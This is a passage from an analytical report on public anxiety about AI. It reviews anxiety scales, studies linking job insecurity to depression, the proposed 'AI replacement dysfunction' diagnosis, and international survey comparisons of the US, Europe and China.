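The scale also has no statement about human extinction, and its emphasis on learning can hide that fear. A programmer who is terrified that AI will kill everyone but enjoys using it might give 1 to all eight learning statements, 7 to the four about misuse and loss of control, and 3 to the other nine. Her total would be 63, below the German average. A retired man who has never heard an extinction warning but dreads new software could give 7 to the learning statements and 2 to everything else, for a total of 82.

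In the German results, retired people averaged 75.0 on the scale and full-time workers 65.9, even though AI can't take a retired person's job. Hajek and colleagues think retired people may be less familiar with the technology. If so, the scale partly measures a long-standing discomfort with new machines that public warnings about AI did not create.

### Why nurses and students can't stand in for a nation

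Much of the research on AI anxiety uses health workers and students, who are easy for university researchers to reach. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* (Kahraman, Yüceler Kaçmaz and Akutay, 2026) is a meta-analysis of five studies covering 926 health workers. The pooled average anxiety score was 59.26, which the paper describes as moderate. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 40.54 to 77.97, and real differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 99.1 percent of the variation in their results.

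Much of those differences comes from the studies using two versions of the scale. Two studies used the full scale and found averages of 76.3 and 73.1. The other three used a 16-statement version, with a maximum score of 112, and found averages of 43.4, 46.1 and 57.6. Pooling the two versions is like averaging marks from two exams with different maximum scores. Because the results disagreed so much, the statistical method gave every study almost the same weight, so 47 operating-room nurses counted for about as much as 402 family doctors. Calling the result "moderate" also implies thresholds that the scale doesn't have.

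All five studies took place in Turkey, and Kahraman and colleagues stopped searching for research in April 2025, a month before Dario Amodei's best-known job forecast. Their pooled score therefore doesn't measure how nurses reacted to the warnings of the past eighteen months, or how Americans did.

Researchers have more recently studied students. Du (2026), in *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, found an average score of 83.85 among 453 Chinese music students between May and July 2026. The students responded to a link shared in class chat groups at five institutions, so those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to take part. Music students also have particular reasons to worry, because AI can now compose and arrange music. Even a random sample would describe only music students, most of whom are young and have not started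 a career.

The German sample is better but not ideal. Hajek and colleagues used quotas to match the population on age, sex and region, but they recruited everyone from a commercial online panel and excluded people over 74. The researchers suspect that people who fear technology seldom join such panels, which would make the true national average higher than 69.6. There seems to be no comparable US survey.

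### AI anxiety and symptoms of illness

Several recent studies compare AI anxiety with mental health symptoms. Hajek and colleagues gave their German respondents the GAD-7 and a similar questionnaire for depressive symptoms. Lițan (2025), in *Mental health in the "era" of artificial intelligence*, studied Romanian adults' stress from having to deal with AI technology, which is related to AI anxiety but not the same. El‐Sayed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, studied burnout among nursing students at four Egyptian universities. Du measured career optimism rather than a symptom, and this is close to what Jensen Huang says the warnings destroy.

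| Study | People | Link with AI anxiety or stress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hajek and colleagues | 3,270 German adults | Anxiety symptoms 0.34, depressive symptoms 0.32 |
| Lițan | 217 Romanian adults | Anxiety symptoms 0.34, depressive symptoms 0.31 |
| El‐Sayed and colleagues | 649 Egyptian nursing students | Burnout 0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Du | 453 Chinese music students | Career optimism −0.46 |

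These figures are correlations or similar coefficients, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in AI anxiety can statistically account for about 12 percent of the differences in anxiety symptoms (0.34 squared). Suppose one German scored 33 points (one standard deviation) higher than another on the AI Anxiety Scale. If GAD-7 scores have a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, we would expect the first person's GAD-7 score to be about 1.5 points higher, a modest difference on a test where mild anxiety starts at 5.

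For comparison, Hajek and colleagues cite correlations with general anxiety symptoms of 0.31 for climate anxiety, 0.64 for fear of war and 0.76 for anxiety about Covid. AI anxiety is therefore much like climate anxiety in that many people report it while having few symptoms, whereas those who feared war or Covid intensely were usually anxious in general. The figures come from different samples and questionnaires, so only the large differences between them are informative.

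All four studies in the table surveyed people only once, so the link may exist at least partly because symptoms cause worry. People who tend to give gloomy or extreme answers will also score high on both questionnaires, which creates a correlation even if neither problem causes the other.

The Egyptian result suggests that AI anxiety does not always go with poor health. El‐Sayed and colleagues chose nursing students at random within each university and year of study, and more than nine in ten of those invited ended up in the sample. After adjusting for the students' confidence and resilience with digital technology, they found no clear link between AI anxiety and burnout. Demanding courses and hospital placements probably wear these students out more than AI does.

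*Social Media Fatigue and Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese University Students*, another one-off survey, found that students with more AI anxiety reported more frequent low mood and loss of interest. The link was stronger among students who placed themselves higher on the social ladder. They may feel they have more to lose if AI devalues professional work, though the researchers did not test any explanation.

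The evidence on sleep is thinner and older. In *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, McNamara and Thornton (2025) cite a nationally representative 2022 survey that found more disturbed sleep among workers anxious about automation. This finding was also a correlation, and the survey was about automation in general.

Following people over time could help show whether worry about AI harms mental health, but the studies that do so have measured something else. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, for example, surveyed students in January, March and June 2026. The researchers measured how dependent students felt on AI, not how much they feared it, and they measured anxiety symptoms only in June. A student who was already anxious in January might have relied on a chatbot because of her anxiety, but in the results her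 dependence would look like the cause.

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) is a review for psychiatrists published in August. It concludes that evidence of a causal link is still limited and calls for studies that measure the same people repeatedly.

### Fear of extinction itself

Extinction is almost absent from this research. Jo lists existential and catastrophic fear of the future as one of five types of AI anxiety, alongside fears about keeping up, losing one's role, being watched or controlled, and blurring the line between people and machines. Jo also describes an older questionnaire by Li and Huang that includes existential risk as one of its eight parts, which researchers could use as a starting point for measuring this fear.

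Li and Huang also write that people might come to fear AI because they have a bad experience with it, see it harm someone else, learn about its risks from the media, or feel uneasy about how uncertain it is. Of these, only learning from the media involves warnings. A fear of extinction can't come from direct experience, so warnings, news and fiction probably contribute more to it than to a copywriter's fear of losing clients. Jo likewise writes that experts' warnings may strengthen existential fears. This is plausible, but Jo offers no study of patients whose fear began with a warning. The review's reference list includes the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, but these measured beliefs about AI's dangers, not fear.

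Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed members of the public in Saudi Arabia through an online form for *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*. Of these studies, it comes closest to the subject of this report, but "existential anxiety" is broader than fear of extinction. In psychology it also covers dread of one's own death and the feeling that life has no meaning, and AI could provoke that feeling in someone who expects humanity to survive. People completed the form only once, so the survey can't show whether warnings started their anxiety or whether it lasted.

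No known study has measured fear of extinction by AI in a representative sample and compared it with mental health symptoms. Yann LeCun's claim that talk of extinction is making high school students depressed has therefore not been tested directly. Hajek and colleagues surveyed only adults and say researchers still need to measure AI anxiety in adolescents.

### Working with AI before ChatGPT

Some larger studies examine whether AI itself harms workers. The best known is *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), by the economists Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella. They used data from 2000 to 2020 from a German survey that follows the same people year after year. They compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the technology spread, which let them subtract changes that affected everybody, such as a recession.

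The researchers found no sizeable effect on workers' wellbeing or mental health. Physical health seemed to improve slightly, perhaps because jobs became less physically demanding. When the researchers instead used workers' own reports of their exposure to AI, they found small negative effects on satisfaction with life and work. This result is harder to interpret because workers who dislike their jobs may notice intrusive technology more.

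Studies elsewhere also report small effects, in both directions. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found that contact with AI at work was associated with slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. The data did not support the researchers' hypothesis that AI harms people by making them feel threatened. *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found better mental health among workers in Chinese cities where industry had adopted more AI, and linked this to changes in pay and in how hard people worked.

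The German study is reassuring about the AI that companies used in the 2010s, such as software that sorts documents or predicts when a machine will break down. It ends two years before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field expected a computer to do a lawyer's or programmer's job. It also measures exposure to AI at work, not to warnings about AI, so it can't show that the warnings are harmless. A German bank clerk in 2018 might have used AI every day without reading a single forecast, while an American primary school teacher in 2026 might never use it and be very frightened by what she hears on podcasts.

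### Job insecurity and depression

People worried about losing their jobs long before they worried about AI. In *Perceived job insecurity, unemployment and depressive symptoms*, Kim and von dem Knesebeck (2015) pooled six studies that followed workers in the United States, Europe and Australia. The researchers in each study asked workers how secure their jobs were and measured their depressive symptoms 2 to 11 years later.

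Insecure workers had 1.29 times the odds of depressive symptoms, with a confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.57. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it. If 10 of 100 secure workers have marked symptoms, this ratio implies that between 12 and 13 of 100 insecure workers do.

Kim and von dem Knesebeck also pooled 14 studies of unemployment and found an odds ratio of 1.19. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the results don't show that fearing job loss is worse than losing a job, but they suggest that the fear can be about as harmful. One explanation is that unemployed people at least know they have lost their jobs, while insecure workers face an uncertain future they feel powerless to change.

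This finding supports critics of job forecasts more than any study of AI anxiety does. If fear of losing a job can cause depression in people who keep it, a forecast of job losses can make people ill even if it turns out to be wrong. The link between this fear and depression was strongest in studies whose participants were under 40 on average, and the most prominent forecasts concern entry-level work.

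*Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms*, a more recent Swedish study, used surveys of 965 women aged 35 or under between 2010 and 2020. Job insecurity predicted depressive symptoms two years later with a standardised coefficient of 0.106. The researchers call this a medium effect for this kind of analysis, which already takes earlier depression into account. Depressive symptoms predicted later insecurity with a coefficient of 0.063, which was not statistically significant.

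This is better evidence that insecurity comes first than any single survey could provide, but it does not prove that the influence runs only one way. The two coefficients are close enough that their difference could be due to chance, so depressed women may well come to feel less secure too.

### A worked example: how many extra cases of depression?

In the Annenberg survey of early 2026, 41 percent of employed Americans worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Combining this figure with the pooled odds ratio gives a rough idea of how much illness such worry could cause.

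The United States has about 160 million workers, so the 41 percent who worry about AI number about 66 million. If 10 percent of them would have marked depressive symptoms in a few years even without this worry, an odds ratio of 1.29 would raise the share to about 12.5 percent. The extra 2.5 percentage points come to about 1.7 million cases, or roughly one for every hundred American workers.

This number depends on assumptions that may be wrong, though a critic could still turn it into an alarming headline. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

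| Assumption | Implied extra cases |
| --- | --- |
| Original calculation | 1.7 million |
| The odds ratio is 1.06, the low end of its interval | 350,000 |
| The odds ratio is 1.57, the high end | 3.2 million |
| Only 5 percent would have symptoms anyway | 890,000 |
| 30 percent of workers are worried, as in Quinnipiac's poll | 1.2 million |
| Other causes explain about half of the link, leaving an odds ratio of 1.15 | 870,000 |
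| Half of the worried workers would feel insecure without AI | 830,000 |
| Only worry that has appeared since April 2025 counts | 500,000 |

Statistical uncertainty alone produces a ninefold range. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the six studies' odds ratios ran from 0.99, which means no effect, to 1.98, and only half were statistically significant. Nobody knows whether American workers who fear AI resemble the people in the studies that found a large effect or those in the studies that found none. The data are also old, collected between 1983 and 2006, when insecure workers mostly feared plant closures and lay-offs that might come within months. Workers might find it easier to put aside a fear of what AI may do in five years.

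The calculation also assumes that a worried answer in a poll means the same as job insecurity in a health study. The two are clearly related. In *Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation*, employees with more AI anxiety felt much less secure in their jobs (coefficient 0.587). But even with a link that strong, many people who are anxious about AI still feel safe at work. Annenberg's question also included losing hours. The estimate could be too low as well as too high, since *No security* (2002), an earlier meta-analysis, suggests that studies with only one question about job insecurity may underestimate its effects.

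Cause and effect are also hard to establish. The better studies adjusted for earlier depression, illness or an anxious personality, but no adjustment is complete, and one of the six studies contributed an unadjusted figure. Studies without adjustments tended to find stronger links, which suggests that other causes explain part of the pooled result.

When people attribute their job insecurity to AI, the harm may be real but might have occurred anyway. For example, a warehouse worker on a short contract may have feared for her job for years and now blame AI for that fear. If she would have been just as insecure without AI, then AI has not increased the number of people harmed by job insecurity.

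The last row is the most relevant to the charge against the warnings. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of workers who were worried rose from 21 to 30 percent. Even if the executives' forecasts caused that entire rise, they would account for only 9 of the current 30 percentage points.

If the last three assumptions in the table all hold, the original estimate of 1.7 million falls to about 130,000. That would still be a large number of people, though the true figure could be zero. A "case" here means a high score on a questionnaire, not a diagnosis. Four of the six studies compared average scores instead of counting cases, and Kim and von dem Knesebeck converted those results into odds ratios.

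The example covers only depression in people with jobs. It leaves out other possible harms, such as anxiety and lost sleep, and the students and job seekers who may worry most about getting a first job. It also can't be used to estimate the effect of extinction warnings, because nobody has an odds ratio for them.

### "AI replacement dysfunction"

McNamara and Thornton, psychiatrists at the University of Florida, proposed the term "AI replacement dysfunction" in September 2025 for distress they expect to see. They define it as an intense and persistent fear of losing one's job or becoming obsolete because of AI, often with serious impairment, in someone without another primary psychiatric disorder. Possible symptoms include insomnia, hopelessness and a lost sense of identity.

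The two psychiatrists present no patients, and in much of the article they predict what clinicians will see. Near the start they cite Amodei's job forecast of May 2025, though they also cite more optimistic estimates. Within four months, then, the forecast was cited in the medical literature as a reason to prepare for a new kind of patient. Their proposal shows that the forecast influenced them, but it isn't evidence that it made anyone ill.

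Their screening test has five statements, each scored from 0 to 4, and they suggest that a total of 10 or more may call for further exploration. Someone who gives the middle answer to all five reaches 10. A call-centre worker whose employer has just announced that AI will replace her team could also reach 10 by truthfully giving 4 to worrying about her job, 4 to feeling that her skills are becoming obsolete and 2 to having trouble imagining a future in her career. She could get this score while sleeping well and applying for other work. The definition mentions impairment, but the test has no question about it.

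McNamara and Thornton acknowledge that nobody has validated the test. They suggest that clinicians could also adapt work-related parts of the GAD-7, but none of its seven questions is about work.

Psychiatrists already diagnose adjustment disorder in people who react to a stressful event, such as losing a job, with unusually severe distress or impairment. To justify a new diagnosis, researchers would have to show that fear of AI has different symptoms, lasts longer or needs different treatment from other fears about work. McNamara and Thornton don't try to show this. Jo argues against creating a separate disorder too early and prefers to treat AI anxiety as a form of stress that can trigger or worsen existing problems. That seems wiser on present evidence, and clinicians can still take a frightened patient seriously without a new diagnosis.

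A name for AI worry could help some patients feel less alone and find it easier to ask for help. It could also lead people with a reasonable worry to believe they have a disorder, especially if clinicians promote the name on social media, as McNamara and Thornton recommend.

### Therapists' reports and advice

Therapists such as Candice Thompson in Silicon Valley are well placed to notice AI anxiety. But they also earn their living from treatment, and some companies use surveys about AI anxiety to attract clients.

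Thriveworks, for example, wrote the article announcing its own figure of one in four Americans, and a country music station in Ohio published it as news. The article combines the statistic with advice from a Thriveworks counsellor and links to the company's website.

Thriveworks supports its figure with a 2026 study of more than 20,000 American adults in JAMA Network Open, which linked heavier use of AI to more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. The study was about using AI, not worrying about it. The link may also arise partly because lonely or depressed people turn to chatbots for company.

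For AI anxiety, Thriveworks suggests journaling, questioning negative thoughts and spending time on human experiences, all of which are cheap and unlikely to hurt anyone. Jo gives a fuller list based on established treatments for other kinds of distress, though few studies have tested those treatments on AI anxiety.

In cognitive behavioural therapy, a patient learns to examine frightening thoughts and replace them with more balanced ones. Jo gives the example of a patient who thinks AI will completely replace her job. The therapist helps her to think instead that AI may automate some tasks but that her judgement and relationships will remain crucial. This works best when the fear is clearly exaggerated. But the comforting thought in this example is also a forecast, and it may be wrong for a translator. Fear of extinction is harder to treat this way, because a therapist can't know whether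 a patient who puts the risk at 10 percent, as Hinton does, is overestimating it.

Acceptance and commitment therapy avoids this problem because the therapist doesn't have to judge the forecast. Patients learn to recognize "I will fail because of AI" as a thought, and to keep doing what matters to them despite the uncertainty. Jo also describes a therapy that helps people whose sense of worth depends too heavily on their job find meaning outside it. Both therapies seem better suited to a danger that may be real.

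Jo also recommends limiting AI news, particularly before bed, because anxious people often search for reassurance and find something more frightening. The advice is based on the assumption that alarming news can prolong anxiety, which critics of the warnings also believe. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of anxious patients to read less about AI for a month.

Teaching people about AI is a more doubtful remedy, although Jo considers it essential. Du found less AI anxiety among students who had taken AI training, but calmer students may be more willing to sign up. In one of the Turkish studies, operating-room nurses became more anxious after a course on AI and robots, but there was no control group, and the nurses may simply have realised how much they didn't know. Wu, Ni and colleagues surveyed 400 students at one Chinese university for *AI anxiety and AI dependence among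 undergraduates* (2026). More anxious students tended to be less confident in using AI, and the link was stronger among those who knew more about it. Learning to use a chatbot may cure a fear of chatbots, but it could have no effect on a fear of losing one's job, or make it worse.

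## The United States, Europe and China compared

Warnings about AI reach other countries within hours. Jacob Coxon explained his resignation from Anthropic to both the BBC and CNN, and people in Helsinki or Rome could read Matt Shumer's essay as easily as people in Ohio. If hearing such warnings makes people worry, people in countries with much the same warnings should be about equally worried. Several large surveys now allow tests of this prediction and of rival explanations, such as distrust of government or slow economic growth.

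### The same questions in many countries

The newest comparison is a survey of 37 countries that Gallup conducted with Microsoft between April and July 2026. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism outweighed concern overall but that Western countries were very worried. People with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of the countries, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. The three exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, explains that Gallup's phrase "Paradox of the Worried West" means that wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future.

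Gallup asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that it first tried asking people whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, but many refused to choose. One South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but he was also uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us", because AI would learn people's weaknesses.

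Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that 74 percent of Americans felt worried about AI and that 90 percent of Chinese respondents had positive feelings about it. Some people in both countries must have reported both worry and positive feelings, so the answers don't lie on a single scale from hope to fear. Curiosity, by far the most common positive feeling, can coexist with fear.

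Other surveys were about concern or jobs. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. A second Pew survey covered 37 countries in 2026, and TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives many of its results. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses data from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes in 29 countries put the same questions to about 42,000 adults. The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on an online survey by the polling company Ipsos. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares public opinion across Western countries.

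The table gives percentages. A dash means that the source named in the row gives no figure.

| Source and sample | Question | United States | China | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begeek, on Gallup, April–July 2026; about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries | Feels worried about AI | 74 | – | Canada 64 |
| The same Gallup survey | Has positive feelings about AI | – | 90 | Singapore 89, Kenya 87 |
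| Pew Research Center, 2025; 25 countries | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50 | left out | Italy 50, India 19, South Korea 16 |
| TechSpot, on Pew, 2026; 37 countries | AI will lead to fewer jobs in the country over 20 years | 71 | – | Australia 76, South Korea 76, Nigeria 26, median 46 |
| Bautista and colleagues, late 2022 to early 2026; 29 countries | Worried that machines, programs and AI will take over many human jobs within 10 years | 68 | left out | Finland 43, Philippines 82, average 60 |
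| Stanford HAI, on Ipsos, March–April 2025; 23,216 adults in 30 countries | AI products make me nervous | – | below 50 | average 52 |
| The same Ipsos survey | AI will make my job better | 33 | – | average 40 |
| YouGov; Western countries | AI will destroy more jobs than it creates | – | left out | Britain 66, Australia 66, lowest country 45 |

Americans were more pessimistic than average about jobs in both surveys that allow a comparison, by 8 points in the ISSP and by 25 in Pew's. Much of the larger gap comes from people in poorer countries who were unsure rather than hopeful. Across Pew's 37 countries, a median of 25 percent were unsure what AI would do to jobs, 13 percent expected little difference and 9 percent expected more jobs. Medians don't add up exactly, but these imply that roughly two thirds of people with an opinion expected fewer jobs.

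South Korea and the Philippines show that people's expectations about AI can differ from how much they worry about it. In 2026, 76 percent of South Koreans expected fewer jobs, but a year earlier only 16 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share Pew found anywhere. In the Philippines, 82 percent told the ISSP that they were worried about AI taking jobs, yet in Pew's survey more Filipinos were unsure about AI's effect on jobs than expected a loss. Opinion may have changed between the surveys. But people in an ageing country that is short of workers can expect machines to take over jobs without much alarm, and people can also worry because they have no idea what will happen.

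Country rankings also depend on how questions are worded. In an Ipsos survey for Google, 33 percent of Americans were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. Pew's figure for June 2026 was only 9 percent (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*), but Pew offers a middle answer and Google's question probably did not. Anyone who compared Google's figure for one country with Pew's for another would mistake this difference in wording for a large difference between the countries.

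### Europe's several publics

Gallup's "worried West" includes some European countries but may not include all of them. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist responsible for the study, told Gault that Britain, the Netherlands, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry, along with Canada and New Zealand. He had not yet seen results for Germany or France. He still called worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon", which seems inconsistent with the Philippines' result in the ISSP and South Korea's in Pew's survey.

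Britain resembles other English-speaking countries more than its neighbours. YouGov found that Britons and Australians were the most likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, at 66 percent. The share was 45 percent in the least pessimistic Western country, where job losses were still by far the most common expectation.

Italy is the clearest exception to any pattern of English speakers being more worried about AI. It was the only country to match the American level of concern in Pew's 2025 survey, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), and Greece came close.

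Opinion in France and Germany has been moving the other way. In the Ipsos surveys that Stanford HAI reproduces, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany between 2022 and 2025, by 10 in France and by 5 in Britain. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared during that period, and Dario Amodei's first big job forecast followed in 2025, about two months after the last survey. The French and German press covered the letter and the statement, but people in both countries still became more favourable to AI. They may also have become more nervous, since a person can see both greater benefits and greater dangers.

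The ISSP included France, Germany, Italy and Poland but not Britain. Bautista and colleagues single out none of the four as unusually worried or unusually calm about jobs. Europe's extremes were Greece, near the top for worry, and Finland and Lithuania, near the bottom. The institutes surveyed their countries at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, so part of the difference between two countries may come from surveying one before ChatGPT became famous and the other afterwards.

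Europeans are more positive when asked about AI in the workplace. In a Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission in spring 2024, 62 percent of people in the European Union viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 84 percent thought these technologies needed careful management to protect workers' privacy and keep decisions transparent. The question combined AI with robots, which many people associate with heavy lifting in factories, so it may have drawn more positive answers than a question about chatbots in offices would.

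In every European country that YouGov surveyed, between 67 and 80 percent of people in work said they weren't worried about AI's effect on their current job, while 16 to 27 percent said they were. Europeans therefore share the American tendency to fear more for the country than for themselves. One British participant in the early Gallup interviews by Lau and Nugroho's team was "not so worried for myself" but was worried about people early in their careers.

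### How much of China's optimism is real

Chinese opinion of AI looks like the reverse of American opinion in most surveys that include China. In Gallup's survey, 35 percent of Chinese respondents used AI every day, and a majority expected it to be good for their country. In the Ipsos data, respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI. Stanford HAI reports that 78 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56 percent across all 30 countries, and that they were also unusually hopeful about its effect on the job market. Less than half of Chinese respondents were nervous about AI, but that could still be a very large minority.

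These figures probably overstate how hopeful Chinese people are about AI, because Ipsos surveys people online and its Chinese respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole. Suppose 70 of every 100 adults resemble the respondents and 80 percent of those 70 are hopeful, but only half of the other 30 are. The survey would show 80 percent, while the true figure would be 71 percent.

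Surveys of work suggest that this bias is real. In a 2025 online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, more than 80 percent of employees in China, India and Nigeria said they used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Measurements from people's devices give a different ranking. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimates that 24.7 percent of people in the richer Global North used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. The survey covers employees and Microsoft's estimate covers the whole population, so both could be accurate. But the Nigerian employees surveyed were disproportionately urban and educated, and such people are much more likely to have jobs in which AI is useful. Differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, though such adjustments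 can't remove all the bias of an online panel.

Opt-in panels can produce badly wrong results even in the United States. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed.

The second reason is caution, since the Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority and a respondent might see criticism of AI as criticism of the state. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people hide. They give a random half of respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see those three plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted it.

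In a 2024 study, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments to measure support for the Communist Party in China. More than 90 percent of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but the list experiments put the figure between 50 and 70 percent. Opinions about chatbots are much less dangerous to voice than opinions about the Party, so people probably hide them less. No comparable experiment on AI seems to exist.

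Neither bias can fully explain why so many people in China report positive feelings about AI. In Gallup's survey, 87 percent of Kenyans, who criticise their government freely, had positive feelings about AI, compared with 90 percent of respondents in China. Even if caution and unrepresentative sampling accounted for 20 of China's 90 points, 70 percent would still have positive feelings.

Chinese people also have worries that surveys of general feeling can miss. Chinese music students scored well above German adults on the AI Anxiety Scale. Students in China face a hard job market. The official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 who had left education reached nearly 19 percent in August 2025. AI is only one possible cause, and probably a small one, but students who can't find a first job may not care how much AI contributed.

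Chinese leaders also acknowledge that AI carries risks. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI would have a systemic impact on the political and security environment, according to Begeek, though he was referring to risks to the state rather than to human survival. Two prominent Chinese researchers, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. On jobs, Chen Deli of the AI company DeepSeek told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI could put many people out of work within five to ten years and present society with an enormous challenge within twenty. That forecast is nearly as severe as Amodei's. But a Chinese audience hears such remarks among constant official messages about AI as a source of growth, and has no equivalent of a researcher who resigns and accuses his employer of gambling with everyone's lives.

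### Trust and the public mood

Lack of trust in government is the explanation that best fits the contrast between America and Asia, because a danger seems smaller to people who expect somebody competent to deal with it. Stanford HAI reports that only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54 percent. The share was 81 percent in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia, both of which are enthusiastic about AI.

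However, trust in government could also follow from opinions about AI. Someone who already dreads the technology may consider any rules inadequate and say that the government is failing. The caution just described also applies to Chinese answers about trusting the government. And people who trust a regulator may still worry about AI. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Yet Italians and Greeks, who live under the EU's rules, were among the most concerned people surveyed.

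Surveys of trust in AI itself are less useful as an explanation. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 39 percent of people in advanced economies and 57 percent in emerging ones trust AI systems. But distrusting AI and worrying about it are nearly the same attitude, so one can't explain the other. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* is more informative. It finds that trust in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rose over the past year in nearly every market it tracks outside the English-speaking countries. The two products are much the same everywhere, so the difference must come largely from something other than how well they work.

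Americans' negative views of AI may simply reflect a general bad mood. In a Gallup survey of more than 100 countries, reported by the Associated Press in Newsday, about a third of Americans named politics and government as their country's most important problem, a higher share than almost anywhere else. Diego-Rosell offers a similar explanation for Egypt and Palestine, where worry and stress were already high and may affect how people react to AI. Palestinians also have a specific reason for hostility to AI, since Israel has used it to choose targets in Gaza.

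South Korea is evidence against the idea that political gloom automatically spreads to AI. South Koreans were about as likely as Americans to name politics as the top problem, but they were the least concerned about AI of all the publics in Pew's 2025 survey. Political gloom may spread to AI only where people connect AI with the politicians or companies they are angry at, as many American liberals now seem to.

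### Growth, kinds of work and job protection

Another theory is that people welcome new technology when recent change has made them richer. Income per person in China, after inflation, is more than five times what it was in 2000. People who have lived through that have good reason to expect new technology to help them too. Americans' average income has risen by a bit more than a third over the same period. Italian incomes have barely grown, and Greek incomes fell sharply after 2009.

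Pew's 2025 results partly support the theory. Italy, Greece and Brazil, whose economies had all done poorly for a decade or more, were among the five most concerned countries, and fast-growing India was among the least concerned. But the other two in the top five were the United States and Australia. The American economy has grown faster than most of Western Europe's since the financial crisis, and Australia went nearly three decades without a recession before 2020. Ireland, where incomes have risen quickly, ranked near the top for worry in Gallup's survey. Growth may help explain why people in Asia are hopeful, but it doesn't explain why Americans are more worried than Germans.

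The kind of work people do may matter more. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* suggests that earlier automation mostly affected factory work, while generative AI takes over service tasks, which are more common in rich countries. On this view, a Nigerian farmer and an American paralegal could hold different opinions of AI and both be reasonable. The theory would also explain why the Philippines, a much poorer country, topped the ISSP's list for worry about jobs. More than a million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced office services, which companies are trying hard to automate.

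If weak job protection were the main cause of worry, Americans should be much more afraid than Europeans for their own jobs. Most American employers can dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason, and many Americans get their health insurance through work. Most European countries require notice, and usually a justification or severance pay. Yet Quinnipiac's figure of 30 percent for American workers is only slightly above the 16 to 27 percent that YouGov found across the West, though the questions differ and YouGov may have asked earlier.

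Other comparisons also count against the theory. South Korea strongly protects regular employees against dismissal, yet 76 percent of its people expect fewer jobs. Greece also protects existing workers, and its people are among the most worried in Europe. Laws against dismissal don't help graduates who can't get hired, and may make employers slower to hire them. Generous unemployment benefits and retraining might calm people more, since they help anyone out of work. Finland offers both and had the lowest level of worry about jobs in the ISSP survey, but one country is weak evidence.

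China has begun to apply its labour law to AI. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company had automated the work of a man who collected map data and dismissed him for that reason. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's choice and not a lawful ground for ending his contract. If many Chinese workers believe the law will protect them in this way, they have one less reason for fear. But Ipsos had already found Chinese respondents hopeful about jobs in spring 2025, so the ruling can't have caused their optimism.

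### Does using AI calm people?

Within countries, people who use AI often are usually less worried about it. The same might be true of whole countries. Singapore is optimistic about AI, and 46 percent of respondents there used it every day, the highest share in Gallup's survey. Perhaps Americans would worry less if more of them used it.

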